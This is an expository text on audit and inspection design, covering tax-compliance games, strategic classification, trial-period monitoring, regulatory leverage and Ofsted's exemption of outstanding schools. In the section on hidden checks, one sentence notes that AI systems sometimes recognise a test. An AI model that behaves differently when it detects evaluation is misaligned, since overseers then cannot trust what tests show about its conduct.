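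Random selection can make it possible to measure the effect of an inspection as well as record what it finds. If OSHA had deliberately chosen every workplace, Johnson and colleagues would have struggled to separate the effect of a visit from the effect of whatever led OSHA to choose that workplace. Lacoste and Farooq relied on random audits in the same way. An authority that wants to target the people who respond most to inspection therefore needs to inspect some people at random first, and probably again from time to time, because their responses may change.

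Random audits recover far less money on average than targeted ones, but doing a few of them loses less money than that gap suggests. An office can free up staff for them by dropping its least promising targeted audits, which probably recover much less than the average.

Random inspections, like targeted ones, reveal only what inspectors can detect. If auditors miss half of what they should find, even a perfectly random sample will underestimate evasion. The authority can sometimes get around this with a separate survey. In Gujarat, the regulator ordered plants to let surveyors in but promised not to use their readings for enforcement, which gave managers less reason to hide anything. Only five of the 960 plants refused to take part.

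## What do opportunists do once they know how inspections are targeted?

Opportunists who know how an authority targets its inspections tend to move to where inspections are rare. In Spain, for example, many firms report revenue just below the level that brings closer monitoring. In theory, an authority can prevent this by making every tempting lie equally unrewarding, but that usually takes more inspections than its budget allows. It also has to keep inspecting after people stop cheating, even though its inspectors then find almost nothing.

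### How large a penalty does a small risk need?

The simplest inspection game extends the earlier calculation for tax fraud to any kind of cheating. An opportunist gains T if no inspector comes, but otherwise loses the gain and pays a penalty of F. Cheating stops paying once the chance of inspection, p, reaches this level:

p = T / (T + F)

Suppose cheating saves $1,000 and the penalty is $4,000. If the chance of inspection is 20%, the opportunist has an 80% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 20% chance of losing $4,000. The expected gain and the expected loss are both $800, so cheating gains nothing on average.

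| Chance of inspection | Penalty needed to deter a $1,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 57% | $750 |
| 20% | $4,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 |
| 1% | $99,000 |

A minimum random inspection rate of 1% would deter every opportunist only if the penalty were 99 times the gain from cheating. The US penalty for civil tax fraud is less than a hundredth of that.

A low minimum inspection rate can still deter some cheating. If an accountant would lose a licence worth $200,000 for any fraud, however small, a 1% risk of being caught is enough to deter frauds worth up to about $2,000. Inspecting past years also helps. If each audit covers the current return and the five before it, a false return can be caught in any of six years. This raises the chance of detection to nearly 6% and lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating to about 16 times the gain. People who dislike risk may also cheat by smaller amounts, although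 Andreoni and colleagues note that in the standard model even they will cheat a little whenever the odds are in their favour.

A 1% inspection floor can measure how much cheating the risk score misses, and it can deter people from cheating for a small gain when they have a lot to lose if caught. It can't deter an opportunist who has a lot to gain and faces an ordinary penalty. To stop that opportunist, the authority needs a much higher chance of inspection or a restriction that makes the cheating impossible.

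### Why more opportunists need not mean more cheating

The simple game treats the chance of inspection as fixed, but a tax agency can look at the returns before deciding how many to audit. Reinganum and Wilde (1983), in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor*, let the agency do this and assume that some taxpayers are always honest. They conclude that the number of opportunists does not affect the total amount of cheating.

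Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) set out the model in *The Tax Compliance Game*. The numbers in the following example are invented. Of 1,000 filers, 600 have a low income and 400 have a high income, and each high-income filer owes $1,000 more in tax than a low-income filer. Some of the 400 are opportunists, who will report a low income if they expect to save money by doing so. The agency never audits a high report, because nobody has a reason to overstate their income. Auditing a low report costs $350 and, if the report is false, brings in the missing $1,000 and a $750 penalty.

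An audit is worth its cost only if the report has at least a 350/1,750, or 20%, chance of being false. If fewer than 20% of low reports were false, the agency would stop auditing and more opportunists would cheat. If more than 20% were false, it would audit every low report and the opportunists would stop cheating. Behavior is stable only when exactly 20% of low reports are false.

There are always 600 true low reports, so there must be 150 false ones to make up 20% of the total. In general, with c as the cost of an audit,

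false reports = true low reports × c / (T + F − c)

The number of opportunists doesn't appear in this formula. If there are more of them, each cheats less often.

| Opportunists among the 400 | Chance that each one cheats | False reports | Share of low reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 75% | 150 | 20% |
| 300 | 50% | 150 | 20% |
| 400 | 37.5% | 150 | 20% |

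The first row shows one way the result can fail. With only 100 opportunists, fewer than 20% of low reports are false even if every opportunist cheats, so the agency audits nobody. Each additional opportunist then adds to the cheating until there are 150 opportunists.

In the other rows, the agency audits 57% of low reports, because at that rate the risk of a $750 penalty cancels out the chance of a $1,000 gain. This takes about 429 audits. Four-fifths of them fall on honest people with low incomes, which is one argument for compensating honest people for being audited.

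The model weakens the case for targeting checks to protect goodwill. If heavy-handed auditing turned 100 honest taxpayers into opportunists, neither total cheating nor the agency's net revenue would change, as long as there were already at least 150 opportunists. *Tax Evasion with a Conscience* (2018) similarly finds, in much of its analysis, that stronger guilt about cheating leaves the amount of evasion unchanged but lets the authority inspect less, which could save a lot of public money.

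However, these results depend on the agency being able to carry out as many audits as it wants. An office with capacity for 50 audits can't carry out 429. Even if it used all 50 on low reports, each report's chance of being audited would be no more than about 8%, so every opportunist would cheat. An increase from 200 opportunists to 300 would then raise the number of false reports from 200 to 300, so losing the goodwill of honest people would directly increase evasion.

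Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, analyse this problem in a population of opportunists only. When the number of audits is limited, each person who cheats lowers the risk for other cheats, because the same auditors have more false returns to check. With a small enough budget, the only equilibrium is for everyone with a high income to cheat. Somewhat larger budgets allow other outcomes, depending on what taxpayers expect each other to do. Even with a fine of three times the evaded tax, universal cheating remains possible unless the agency can audit more than a quarter of taxpayers. The IRS was auditing about 2% at the time.

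Most tax agencies are much closer to the second case, so the claim that the number of opportunists doesn't matter probably doesn't fit them well. It fits better when an authority can easily move inspectors to a small group where cheating has increased.

### How honest people give cheats cover

When income has only two possible levels, an opportunist can lie only by reporting the low level when their income is high. In *Honesty and Evasion in the Tax Compliance Game*, Erard and Feinstein (1994) study honest and dishonest taxpayers whose incomes can take any value, so an opportunist has to decide both whether to lie and how much to hide.

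If everyone were an opportunist, this game would have an equilibrium in which everyone hid the same amount of income, say $10,000. The agency would then know that a person who reported $50,000 had earned $60,000, and it could work out everyone's income this way before it audited anyone.

Honest taxpayers remove this certainty. A report of $50,000 may come from an honest person who earned $50,000 or from an opportunist who earned more. The more honest people earn that amount, the less likely an audit is to find anything, which makes it easier for opportunists to go undetected. How much income an opportunist hides therefore depends on how many people earn each amount, and it generally varies with income.

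According to Andreoni and colleagues, this makes the model's predictions more realistic. Some audits find cheating and others find an honest return, as happens in practice. Taxpayers who report high incomes still aren't audited, but below that level the chance of an audit rises gradually as reported income falls. Less convincingly, the model assumes that taxpayers can work out the chance of an audit for every possible report. Surveys suggest that most people have only a rough idea of the average chance and hardly any idea of how it changes with the income they report.

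### Why a successful rule is hard to keep

In these models, the agency decides whom to audit after seeing the returns. It could do better with commitment, which means binding itself in advance to an inspection rule.

Andreoni and colleagues give an example in which incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $40,000 and the tax rate is 30%. The penalty is twice the unpaid tax, an audit costs $500, and the agency can audit 20% of returns. Its best rule is to audit one-third of reports below $32,000 and none at or above it. (They print the cutoff as $36,000, but only $32,000 fits their audit budget and revenue figure.) A one-third chance of an audit is just enough to deter cheating at this penalty, so everyone who earns less than $32,000 reports truthfully. Everyone who earns more reports exactly $32,000 and is never audited.

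This rule brings in an average of $8,420 per return after audit costs. An agency that couldn't commit to a rule would collect only $7,520. The rule is hardly fair, though, because the agency audits only honest people who earn less than $32,000, while someone who earns $40,000 can safely evade $2,400 in tax.

The announced policy is also hard to keep to, because the agency must pay to audit people it knows to be honest, and those audits uncover no unpaid tax. Once the returns are in, the agency could save money by cancelling these audits, or find more cheating by auditing people who reported exactly $32,000 instead. If taxpayers expect it to do either, the threat no longer deters cheating. Graetz and colleagues call such announcements "empty threats" and leave them out of their model for this reason.

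The temptation is stronger if the agency judges its auditors by what they find. If a rule deterred all cheating among the people it selected for audit, the IRS's no-change rate would be 100%, and a manager who measured performance by that rate would conclude that the auditors were wasting their time.

In *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012) reasoned that auditors who want to catch as many cheats as possible will keep moving to whichever group of firms has the highest share of cheats. Firms in that group then cheat less, until audits are equally likely to succeed in every group the auditors visit. Data from INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes, were consistent with this pattern, though that doesn't prove that catching cheats was the auditors' aim.

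Di Porto and colleagues then used their model to estimate what INPS would gain by committing to a rule that audited only firms reporting less than a certain amount. Revenue would rise by only about 5%, partly because INPS was already collecting more than 80% of the most it could collect. If that is typical, an authority that can't commit to a rule loses some revenue, but not much. The estimate relies on the model to infer how much tax firms were evading, because the audits were not random.

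They also show that the way auditors are rewarded affects revenue. In an example where half of firms are honest, paying auditors for each cheat they catch raises about 3% more revenue than paying them in proportion to the tax they recover. Auditors paid by the amount recovered concentrate on large firms, which leaves small ones too little deterred from cheating.

Andreoni and colleagues describe a proposal to make commitment easier, in which the government rewards the agency for using its full audit budget when it finds no cheating, and in proportion to the fines when it does. This gives auditors a reason to carry out audits that they expect to find nothing, but it may also tempt them to invent offences or take bribes. The IRS already seems to spend a modest amount on auditing types of return that yield little, presumably to keep those taxpayers honest in future years. A random floor is also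 fairly easy to commit to, because outsiders can check whether the agency carried out the promised number of audits without judging how it chose them.

### Auditing the signs that people can fake

Opportunists can also avoid inspection by changing the signs that a risk score uses. Mimicry, an opportunist's imitation of trustworthy agents' observable behaviour, may take years of building a good record, or may only require a different number on a form. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. The usual advice is to give less weight to any sign that is easy to fake, but this loses useful information about honest people. Researchers have recently studied whether the authority can keep using such signs if it audits some of them.

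*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) models people who receive a benefit, or escape further scrutiny, if their score passes a threshold. The score combines facts the authority already knows with facts people report about themselves. Lying carries no penalty unless an audit exposes it, in which case the person loses the benefit and pays a fine. The authority tries to minimize the strongest incentive to lie that anyone still has.

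The best policy is to give an equal chance of an audit to everyone who passed the threshold and could have done so by lying. People who would have passed on the known facts alone need no audit, and the authority should always audit anyone whose report is impossible. The chances have to be equal because every lie that passes the threshold is worth the same to the liar. If the authority checked one kind of claim less than another, liars would make that claim.

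Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a benefit and that 200 of them qualify only because of what they reported about themselves. If the authority can do 50 audits and picks randomly among those 200, each faces a 25% chance of being audited, which is enough to deter lying if the fine is three times the value of the benefit. If it spread the audits over all 1,000 applicants, the fine would have to be nineteen times the value to deter lying. If it used a risk score to pick the 50 most suspicious of the 200, a liar who knew the score could make a claim that resembled those of the other 150 and face no risk of an audit.

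This policy combines targeting with uniform control. It targets people who could have gained from a lie and treats them all alike. People can hide signs of dishonesty much more easily than they can hide that they stood to gain. The policy may also be less insulting, since an audit implies only that the person had an opportunity to cheat.

When the benefit is scarce and goes to the highest-scoring applicants, a uniform audit of the winners is only approximately the best policy. Estornell and colleagues also prove that finding out whether any audit policy would make everyone tell the truth can be computationally intractable, even with only two applicants.

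In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), Das, Yu and Zhang allow some lies to be worth more than others. They assume that the authority commits to its audit rates, that the penalty is at least as large as the payment a liar would receive, and that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority.

Suppose that a benefit pays $100, $200 or $300 depending on need, and that anyone caught lying loses twice the amount they claimed. If the authority audits 12.5% of $200 claims and 25% of $300 claims, a false claim of either kind is worth $150 on average. People entitled to $100 will lie, but people entitled to $200 won't, because they get more by claiming honestly. To deter everyone, the authority would have to audit slightly more than 25% of $200 claims and slightly more than a third of $300 claims.

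Das and colleagues prove that people always lie if the best available lie is worth more than their honest claim, and tell the truth if it is worth less. The authority can quickly compute a nearly optimal audit rule, which may tolerate some lying, depending on the cost of audits. The authority can also influence which lies people tell. In the example, auditing slightly more of the $300 claims would lead all the liars to claim $200 instead.

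Das and colleagues find that the authority gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing how many people have made each claim, at least when each person is too small a part of the population to affect the totals and one further technical condition holds. A fixed rule is simpler to announce, and outsiders can more easily see whether the authority has kept to it.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the authority design the score and the audits together, with a separate audit rate for each sign that people can fake. They assume that people know these rates before acting and that the chance of detection depends on which sign someone fakes rather than on how much they exaggerate.

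In the main example, an applicant can win approval by earning a genuine credential at a cost of 0.6, faking an income figure at a cost of 0.3, or faking an asset figure at a cost of 0.2. Being caught adds 2 to the cost of faking. If the authority checks 5% of income figures and 5% of asset figures, faking the assets has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes them. If it checks 40% of each, the expected cost of the same lie rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

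By the same arithmetic, checking 20% of asset figures and 15% of income figures would have been enough, because either lie would then cost 0.6, the same as the credential. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that an authority should audit only as much as it takes to deter faking. Audits sometimes accuse honest people by mistake, and once nobody is faking, more audits only add to these false accusations. If some people would lose much less than others by being caught, the best policy may leave some faking undeterred, so finding a few cheats doesn't mean the policy has failed.

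The applicant cares only about the chance of detection multiplied by the loss, so an authority could deter cheating equally well with rare checks and severe penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations would prefer this because checks cost money, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would prefer more checks and milder penalties. The harm of false accusations is a good reason not to compensate for a 1% inspection floor by setting the penalty at 99 times the gain, since that penalty would ruin any honest person an inspector wrongly accused.

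All three models assume that people know the audit rates and respond to them rationally. The models show what an authority should fear from well-informed opportunists, but not how many people behave this way.

### What firms did when they knew the line

There is good evidence that many firms respond to a known threshold. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that an unusually large number of firms reported revenue just below this threshold. An earlier version of their paper estimates that some firms cut their reported revenue by up to 7.5% to stay under it, equivalent to reporting €6 million instead of nearly €6.5 million.

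A firm could stay below the line by hiding sales or by selling less, and either could explain why firms' revenue growth slowed as they approached it. But Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also found signs that firms below the line misreported their spending on materials and labour, which suggests that at least some of the response was evasion. The response was stronger in industries where transactions leave more of a paper trail, probably because closer monitoring is a greater threat when inspectors have more records to compare.

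Under Italy's Sector Studies scheme, the tax agency told small firms and self-employed people how much revenue they had to report to lower their risk of an audit. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied 26.6 million tax files from 2007 to 2016 and found that firms adjusted their reports to these thresholds. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer behaviour when audit rules are known*, examined 23,000 manufacturing firms in 2005 and found that they tended to report less when they knew their chance of an audit was lower.

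A line like Italy's can therefore encourage firms below it to report more and firms above it to report less. Even the extra reporting may not raise much tax because, as Di Gregorio and Paradisi point out, a firm that reports more revenue can also claim higher costs.

Instead of using a fixed cutoff, an authority can audit the lowest reports it receives. Taxpayers then can't know in advance how much they must report to avoid an audit, because it depends on what everyone else reports. Casagrande, Di Cagno and colleagues (*The Effect of Competition on Tax Compliance*, 2015) compared this rule with random audits in a laboratory experiment with 138 students. Auditing the lowest reports made participants compete to avoid being at the bottom, and it could raise compliance under a wide range of tax rates, fines and audit rates. The researchers recommend it only for groups of taxpayers with similar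 incomes. In a mixed group, the lowest reports may simply come from the poorest people.

Most tax agencies prefer to keep their audit rules secret. Secrecy makes it harder for opportunists to stay just outside the criteria for an audit, but it also gives up some deterrence, because people can't respond to a risk they don't know about. Di Gregorio and Paradisi cite earlier work by the economist Edward Lazear suggesting that disclosure is most useful when cheating costs people little and the authority can afford few checks. A few unpredictable audits may deter no one, but announcing the same number and concentrating them on one group can at least deter that group.

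An authority can keep its scoring formula secret and still announce the penalties and the minimum chance that any return will be audited at random. Knowing that minimum doesn't help an opportunist avoid it, because no change to a return can lower the chance of an audit below that level.

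## Can an opportunist earn lighter scrutiny by behaving well during a trial period?

An opportunist can often earn lighter scrutiny by behaving well during a trial period, and has more reason to do so when lighter scrutiny is worth more. Watching everyone closely during the trial doesn't reveal the opportunists, because they then behave as well as everyone else. A principal learns more by checking seldom enough that some opportunists risk misbehaving. The principal can also return anyone who fails a later check to stricter scrutiny. In theory and in the laboratory, though, many agents under such a scheme behave well mainly while they are under the stricter scrutiny.

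### Why close monitoring teaches so little

*How often should you open the door?* (Ichino and Muehlheusser, 2003) gives the example of a woman who wants to know whether her fiancé will be faithful. If she spends every hour with him, she learns how he behaves when she is there, but not how he will behave during the marriage, when they will often be apart. An employer who watches a new worker constantly has the same problem.

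The model has two types of agent. Good types always work during the trial because effort costs them nothing. Bad types are opportunists, and each has a private cost of working, c, between 0 and 1. Anyone who gets through the trial receives a reward t worth more than 1, such as a permanent job. The principal checks each agent with probability q, and checks are free and never wrong. The principal can dismiss agents only during the trial, so a bad type who survives it never works again.

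A bad type who works during the trial pays c and is sure of the reward. One who shirks saves c but loses the reward with probability q, an expected loss of q × t. A bad type therefore shirks when

c > q × t

If the reward is 2 and the chance of a check is 25%, the expected loss from shirking is 0.5. A bad type will therefore shirk if its cost of working is 0.7 but work if that cost is 0.3.

Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of bad types who shirk is then 1 − q × t, and the principal catches a fraction q of them:

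share caught = q × (1 − q × t)

The share of bad types caught is zero when q is 0, because the principal never looks, and zero again when q reaches 1/t, because nobody shirks. The curve between those points is symmetrical, so it peaks halfway, at q = 1/(2t). At that rate half of the bad types shirk, and the principal catches 1/(4t) of all bad types.

| Chance of a check | Bad types who shirk, t = 2 | Bad types caught, t = 2 | Bad types who shirk, t = 4 | Bad types caught, t = 4 |
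|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 80% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 75% | 9.4% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a reward of 2, the principal should monitor 25% of agents and will catch 12.5% of the bad types. With a reward of 4, the principal should monitor only 12.5% of agents and will catch 6.25% of the bad types. If the principal doubled the reward but still monitored 25% of agents, they would catch nobody.

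A good trial record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness when the reward for it is larger. If 10% of newcomers are bad types, the best possible trial lowers their share of those who remain to 8.9% when the reward is 2, but only to 9.4% when the reward is 4.

Passing a check is better evidence of trustworthiness than getting through the trial unchecked. With a reward of 2 and the best monitoring rate, about 5% of the people who pass a check are bad types, while the share is still 10% among those who were never checked. Official records often obscure this difference. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, notes that regulators usually class a polluter as compliant until they show that it isn't. He cites a 1979 General Accounting Office estimate that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits were in fact compliant.

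The exact figures depend on how the costs are spread. If every bad type had a cost close to 1, a principal offering a reward of 2 could check just under half of the agents, and nearly all the bad types would still shirk. The checks would catch almost half of them, but the principal would need to know their costs to choose how many agents to check.

### What the trial model leaves out

The principal will find it hard to keep to the best monitoring rate. Once the agents have chosen, half of the bad types have shirked, and the principal could catch them all by checking everyone, which costs nothing in the model. But if agents expect this, they all work and the principal learns nothing from the trial. Ichino and Muehlheusser assume that the principal can commit to a rate in advance. Keeping that commitment means leaving shirkers unchecked, whereas in the tax models it meant auditing people the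 agency knew to be honest.

The model also assumes that agents' work during the trial is unimportant. That may be reasonable for a trainee who files old invoices, but not for one who handles dangerous drugs. Ichino and Muehlheusser acknowledge that the best monitoring rate rises when work during the trial matters.

They also assume that nothing can make an opportunist work after the trial. But a tax office can still audit someone after ten good years, so it loses less by misjudging them. More effective later checks make it less important for the trial to sort people correctly.

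Nobody in the model minds being watched, either. A reciprocator who gives less under close supervision could look worse during a trial than an opportunist on their best behaviour. Light monitoring also reduces this risk, so accounting for reciprocators probably strengthens the case for it.

Some evidence suggests that people behave better during a trial. Ichino and Riphahn (2001), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, followed 858 white-collar workers whom a large Italian bank hired between 1993 and 1995. The workers gained protection against dismissal after their twelfth week, and their days absent per week then more than doubled. Ichino and Riphahn point out that absence should have risen smoothly rather than jumped if workers had just been learning what their colleagues did.

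According to Ichino and Muehlheusser, 42% of the workers were never absent, during probation or afterwards, and the increase in absence after probation came from the rest. Some of that increase may not have been shirking, since people on probation may come to work when they are ill, but either way, good attendance during the twelve weeks of probation was a poor guide to later attendance.

### Letting agents move between light and strict groups

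In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington analysed a scheme in which no record is ever final. He wanted to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules although regulators rarely punished violations. Heyes quotes his example of Connecticut, where the authorities recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and the average penalty was $221.

Harrington's regulator divides firms into a light group, with few inspections and small fines or none, and a strict group, with more inspections and larger fines. If an inspector finds a firm in the light group breaking the rules, the firm moves to the strict group. If an inspector finds a firm in the strict group complying, the firm has some chance of moving back.

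Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The light group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. After each round there was a 90% chance of another. If complying costs a firm 200 a round, a firm in the strict group that considers only the current round would violate, because the expected fine is only 150.

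But a firm that complies may also get out of the strict group. If the regulator releases 90% of the firms it finds complying, the chance of getting out is 45% a round. A firm in the light group can violate at an expected cost of only 10 a round until an inspector catches it. Counting all future rounds, being in the light group is worth about 277 more than being in the strict one, so the chance of getting there adds about 112 to the reward for complying. Economists call this extra incentive leverage. Adding the expected fine of 150 that the firm avoids brings the total reward to 262, more than the 200 that compliance costs.

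Leverage can produce more compliance from the same number of inspections. Suppose the regulator inspects 5% of the light group and 40% of the strict group each round, fines only firms in the strict group, and returns 30% of the firms it finds complying there to the light group. With the same fine of 300 and the same cost of compliance, about 29 of every 100 firms will be in the strict group and complying at any time, and the regulator will carry out about 15 inspections per 100 firms each round. If it spread those 15 inspections evenly across all firms, the expected fine for violating would be about 46 and no firm would comply. If it used them all on one fixed set of firms, it would have to inspect each with a two-thirds chance to make it comply, so only about 23 would comply.

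The other 71 firms are in the light group, and all of them are violating. Opportunists therefore earn lighter scrutiny by complying, then break the rules once they have it. Only firms that can comply very cheaply obey the rules in both groups.

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that the scheme has no advantage if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time, so it helps only when the regulator has to settle for partial compliance. A firm that always complies never faces a fine, so being moved to the strict group is no threat to it. The regulator therefore has to inspect the light group as often as it would inspect everyone under a single rule.

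Harrington also assumed that firms were identical and that the regulator knew their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold if those costs are private, as they are for an authority that can't tell types apart.

Friesen proposes a variant in which the regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the light group. A firm can leave the strict group only by passing an inspection. This variant needs fewer inspections than Harrington's, but it isn't feasible when compliance is very expensive or the regulator wants a high compliance rate. A good record never protects a firm from being randomly moved back into the strict group, and a random floor has much the same effect.

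### What people did in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students each make 61 choices about whether to comply. They varied the cost of complying and the chance that a student in the strict group would move back to the light group after passing an inspection. The table shows how often students in the strict group failed to comply, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Cost of complying | 90% chance of release | 10% chance of release |
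|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% (0%) | 22% (0%) |
| 200 | 37% (0%) | 49% (100%) |
| 375 | 64% (100%) | 81% (100%) |

When complying cost 200, a good chance of release reduced violations from 49% to 37%. The model predicted a fall from 100% to zero, so leverage had an effect, but a much weaker one than predicted. The reduction was larger late in the sessions, from 47% to 29%, when participants had more experience. In the light group, participants violated between 73% and 93% of the time, except when complying cost almost nothing.

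Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gap between theory and behaviour to ordinary mistakes, which people make more often when they lose little by them. They expect a firm to comply about half the time if compliance is only slightly better for it than violation. That is the case in the example with 15 inspections, where the incentive to comply is about 205 and the cost is 200. A regulator would have to inspect more or impose larger fines to leave a safer margin.

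*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared Harrington's and Friesen's schemes with random auditing and found a trade-off between more compliance and fewer inspections. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's rules, participants complied 12% of the time in the light group and 75% in the strict group, close to the rates Cason and Gangadharan found.

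We can learn little about trustworthy agents from either experiment. All of Cason and Gangadharan's participants broke the rules at least a third of the time, perhaps because violations harmed nobody.

Regulators use similar schemes outside the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes serious or repeat offenders against air pollution rules as "high priority violators", which face more inspections and higher fines. Blundell and colleagues describe in a 2019 draft how a Texas oil refinery entered this class after a leak in 2011. When it had another small release the following year, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery left the class in 2013, after investing twice in pollution controls.

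The published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this kind of record-based enforcement, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage at its current level. These figures come from a model of plants' investment decisions, and in the draft the comparison removed only the escalation of fines. They are better evidence for punishing a bad record than for relaxing inspections after a good one.

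### What happens if movement stops

The scheme depends on firms moving both into and out of the strict group. If firms can't leave the strict group, or are as likely to leave after violating as after complying, the extra 112 disappears. The firm then violates, because complying costs 200 and the expected fine is only 150. Friesen notes that in this case the scheme is no better than ordinary inspection.

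A regulator could cause this by accident if it cut inspections of the strict group. Firms leave that group only when an inspector visits and finds them complying, so fewer inspections lower both the expected fine and the chance of release. Firms that had been complying in order to get out might stop.

If firms never move from the light group to the strict one, a good record earns a permanent exemption from strict scrutiny. An opportunist then has reason to comply only until it gets the exemption. Some real programmes that reward a good record come close to this.

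In theory, a permanent punishment can work better than a permanent reward. Cason and Gangadharan describe a scheme by the economist Joseph Greenberg that adds a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm ever leaves. The threat of being placed there can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes wrongly record a violation, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, however well it behaves, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every round.

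### Which signs are hard to copy?

As in the trial, an opportunist gains by copying a sign of trustworthiness when it gives up less by copying than it would expect to lose from being found out, q × t. Opportunists are therefore less likely to copy a sign when they would have to give up a lot, when they think nobody is looking, or when the reward for copying is small.

An expensive requirement helps identify trustworthy people only if the expense falls mainly on opportunists. A $5,000 application fee costs everyone the same, so it screens out poor applicants as well as dishonest ones. Now suppose a café owner has $20,000 a year in untraceable cash sales and would owe $5,000 in tax on them. Declaring the sales costs an opportunist $5,000 they would otherwise keep, but it costs an honest owner nothing extra because they would pay the tax anyway. An opportunist won't declare the cash if a good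 record saves only $2,000 a year in audit trouble, but will if it also wins contracts worth $10,000 a year.

A long record of good behaviour is harder to fake than a short one because an opportunist has to forgo the gains from cheating every year. This advantage shrinks if longer records earn larger rewards. An opportunist who expects twenty years without an audit may find it worthwhile to file honest returns for five.

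Opportunists respond to how likely they think a check is, which may differ from the true chance. In the trial model with a reward of 2, a monitoring rate of 25% catches 12.5% of the bad types if they know the rate. If they all thought nobody was checking, they would all shirk, and the same number of checks would catch 25%. Secretly checking everyone would catch them all. The telephone fundraising experiment similarly made checks seem rarer than they were.

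A sign can also be informative because nobody knows it will count. Herz and Zihlmann's online workers didn't know that the time they spent on their first batch of pictures might show who was diligent. If an employer announced that slow workers would escape control, a lazy worker could appear diligent by leaving the page open while doing something else.

Hidden checks rarely stay secret. Once people learn about them, they may suspect them everywhere, which improves their behaviour but makes it less informative about whether they are trustworthy. Reciprocators may also resent having been watched. Some agents may be able to tell when they are under observation; AI systems, for example, sometimes recognise a test.

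The stakes during the trial also matter. A cashier who handles $20 notes honestly for a month has given little evidence about what they would do with the keys to the safe. In the trial model with a reward of 2 and checks on 25% of agents, bad types shirk if avoiding the work is worth more than 0.5 to them. If the trial involves only minor tasks, where avoiding the work is worth at most 0.1, every bad type will work, and the principal will learn nothing about what they would do when more was at stake.

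A principal who raises the stakes to match the later job gets better evidence but risks real losses, since an opportunist may decide it is worth cheating during the trial. The principal can avoid these losses by making the stakes only look real, for example by giving the cashier a safe full of money that the bank has marked and can recover. This works only if the cashier believes they could steal the money and keep it.

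## What happened when a good record exempted organisations from inspection?

From 2012 to 2020, England exempted schools with the top inspection grade from routine inspection. When inspectors returned, they started with the schools that had waited longest, and 83% of those they graded in the first full year lost the top grade. The exemption had kept people from knowing how many schools fell short of that grade, but it is much less clear that it made any of them worse. American workplaces and Italian taxpayers have earned lighter scrutiny in similar ways, and the evidence about its effects is also incomplete.

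### England's outstanding schools

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give each one an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In 2012 the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection. The Department for Education's *Removal of the outstanding exemption* (2020) gives the policy's aims as rewarding high performers, letting them work with less intervention, and concentrating inspection where it was most needed.

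Ofsted could still inspect an exempt school if complaints or data on its results and staff raised concern, or if it changed significantly, for example by taking in a new age group. In 2018/19 it inspected 11% of exempt schools. But the law ruled out routine visits and no exempt schools were picked at random, so a school that raised no concern and made no such change had no chance of an inspection.

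Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) gives rounded figures for what happened to these schools.

| Between 2012 and 2020 | Schools |
|---|---|
| Outstanding when the exemption began | 3,900 |
| Kept the grade without any inspection | 1,400 |
| Kept the grade after an inspection | 570 |
| Lost the grade after an inspection | 1,900 |
| Newly graded outstanding | 1,500 |
| Outstanding when the exemption ended | 3,400 |

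Nearly two-thirds of the original schools had an inspection at some point, and about three-quarters of those lost the grade. One would expect a high rate of loss if Ofsted mostly visited schools it was worried about.

When the exemption ended, 43% of exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection. In 2021/22, Ofsted gave graded inspections to 371 previously exempt schools, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Only 17% stayed outstanding, while 62% fell to good, 17% required improvement and 4% were inadequate.

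Most of these schools were still rated good or better, but 21%, or about 78 schools, fell into the bottom two grades. Ofsted had assessed their risk many times without finding enough concern to justify a visit.

The risk assessment may not have separated weak schools from strong ones very well. During the exemption, when Ofsted mostly inspected schools because of a concern, 20% of its inspections ended in one of the bottom two grades. Schools that had never caused enough concern to be inspected should have done much better, but they did about the same when they were inspected later. This comparison is rough, because the later inspections came after a longer wait and applied a different standard, and some of the earlier ones followed a change such as a new age group rather than a concern.

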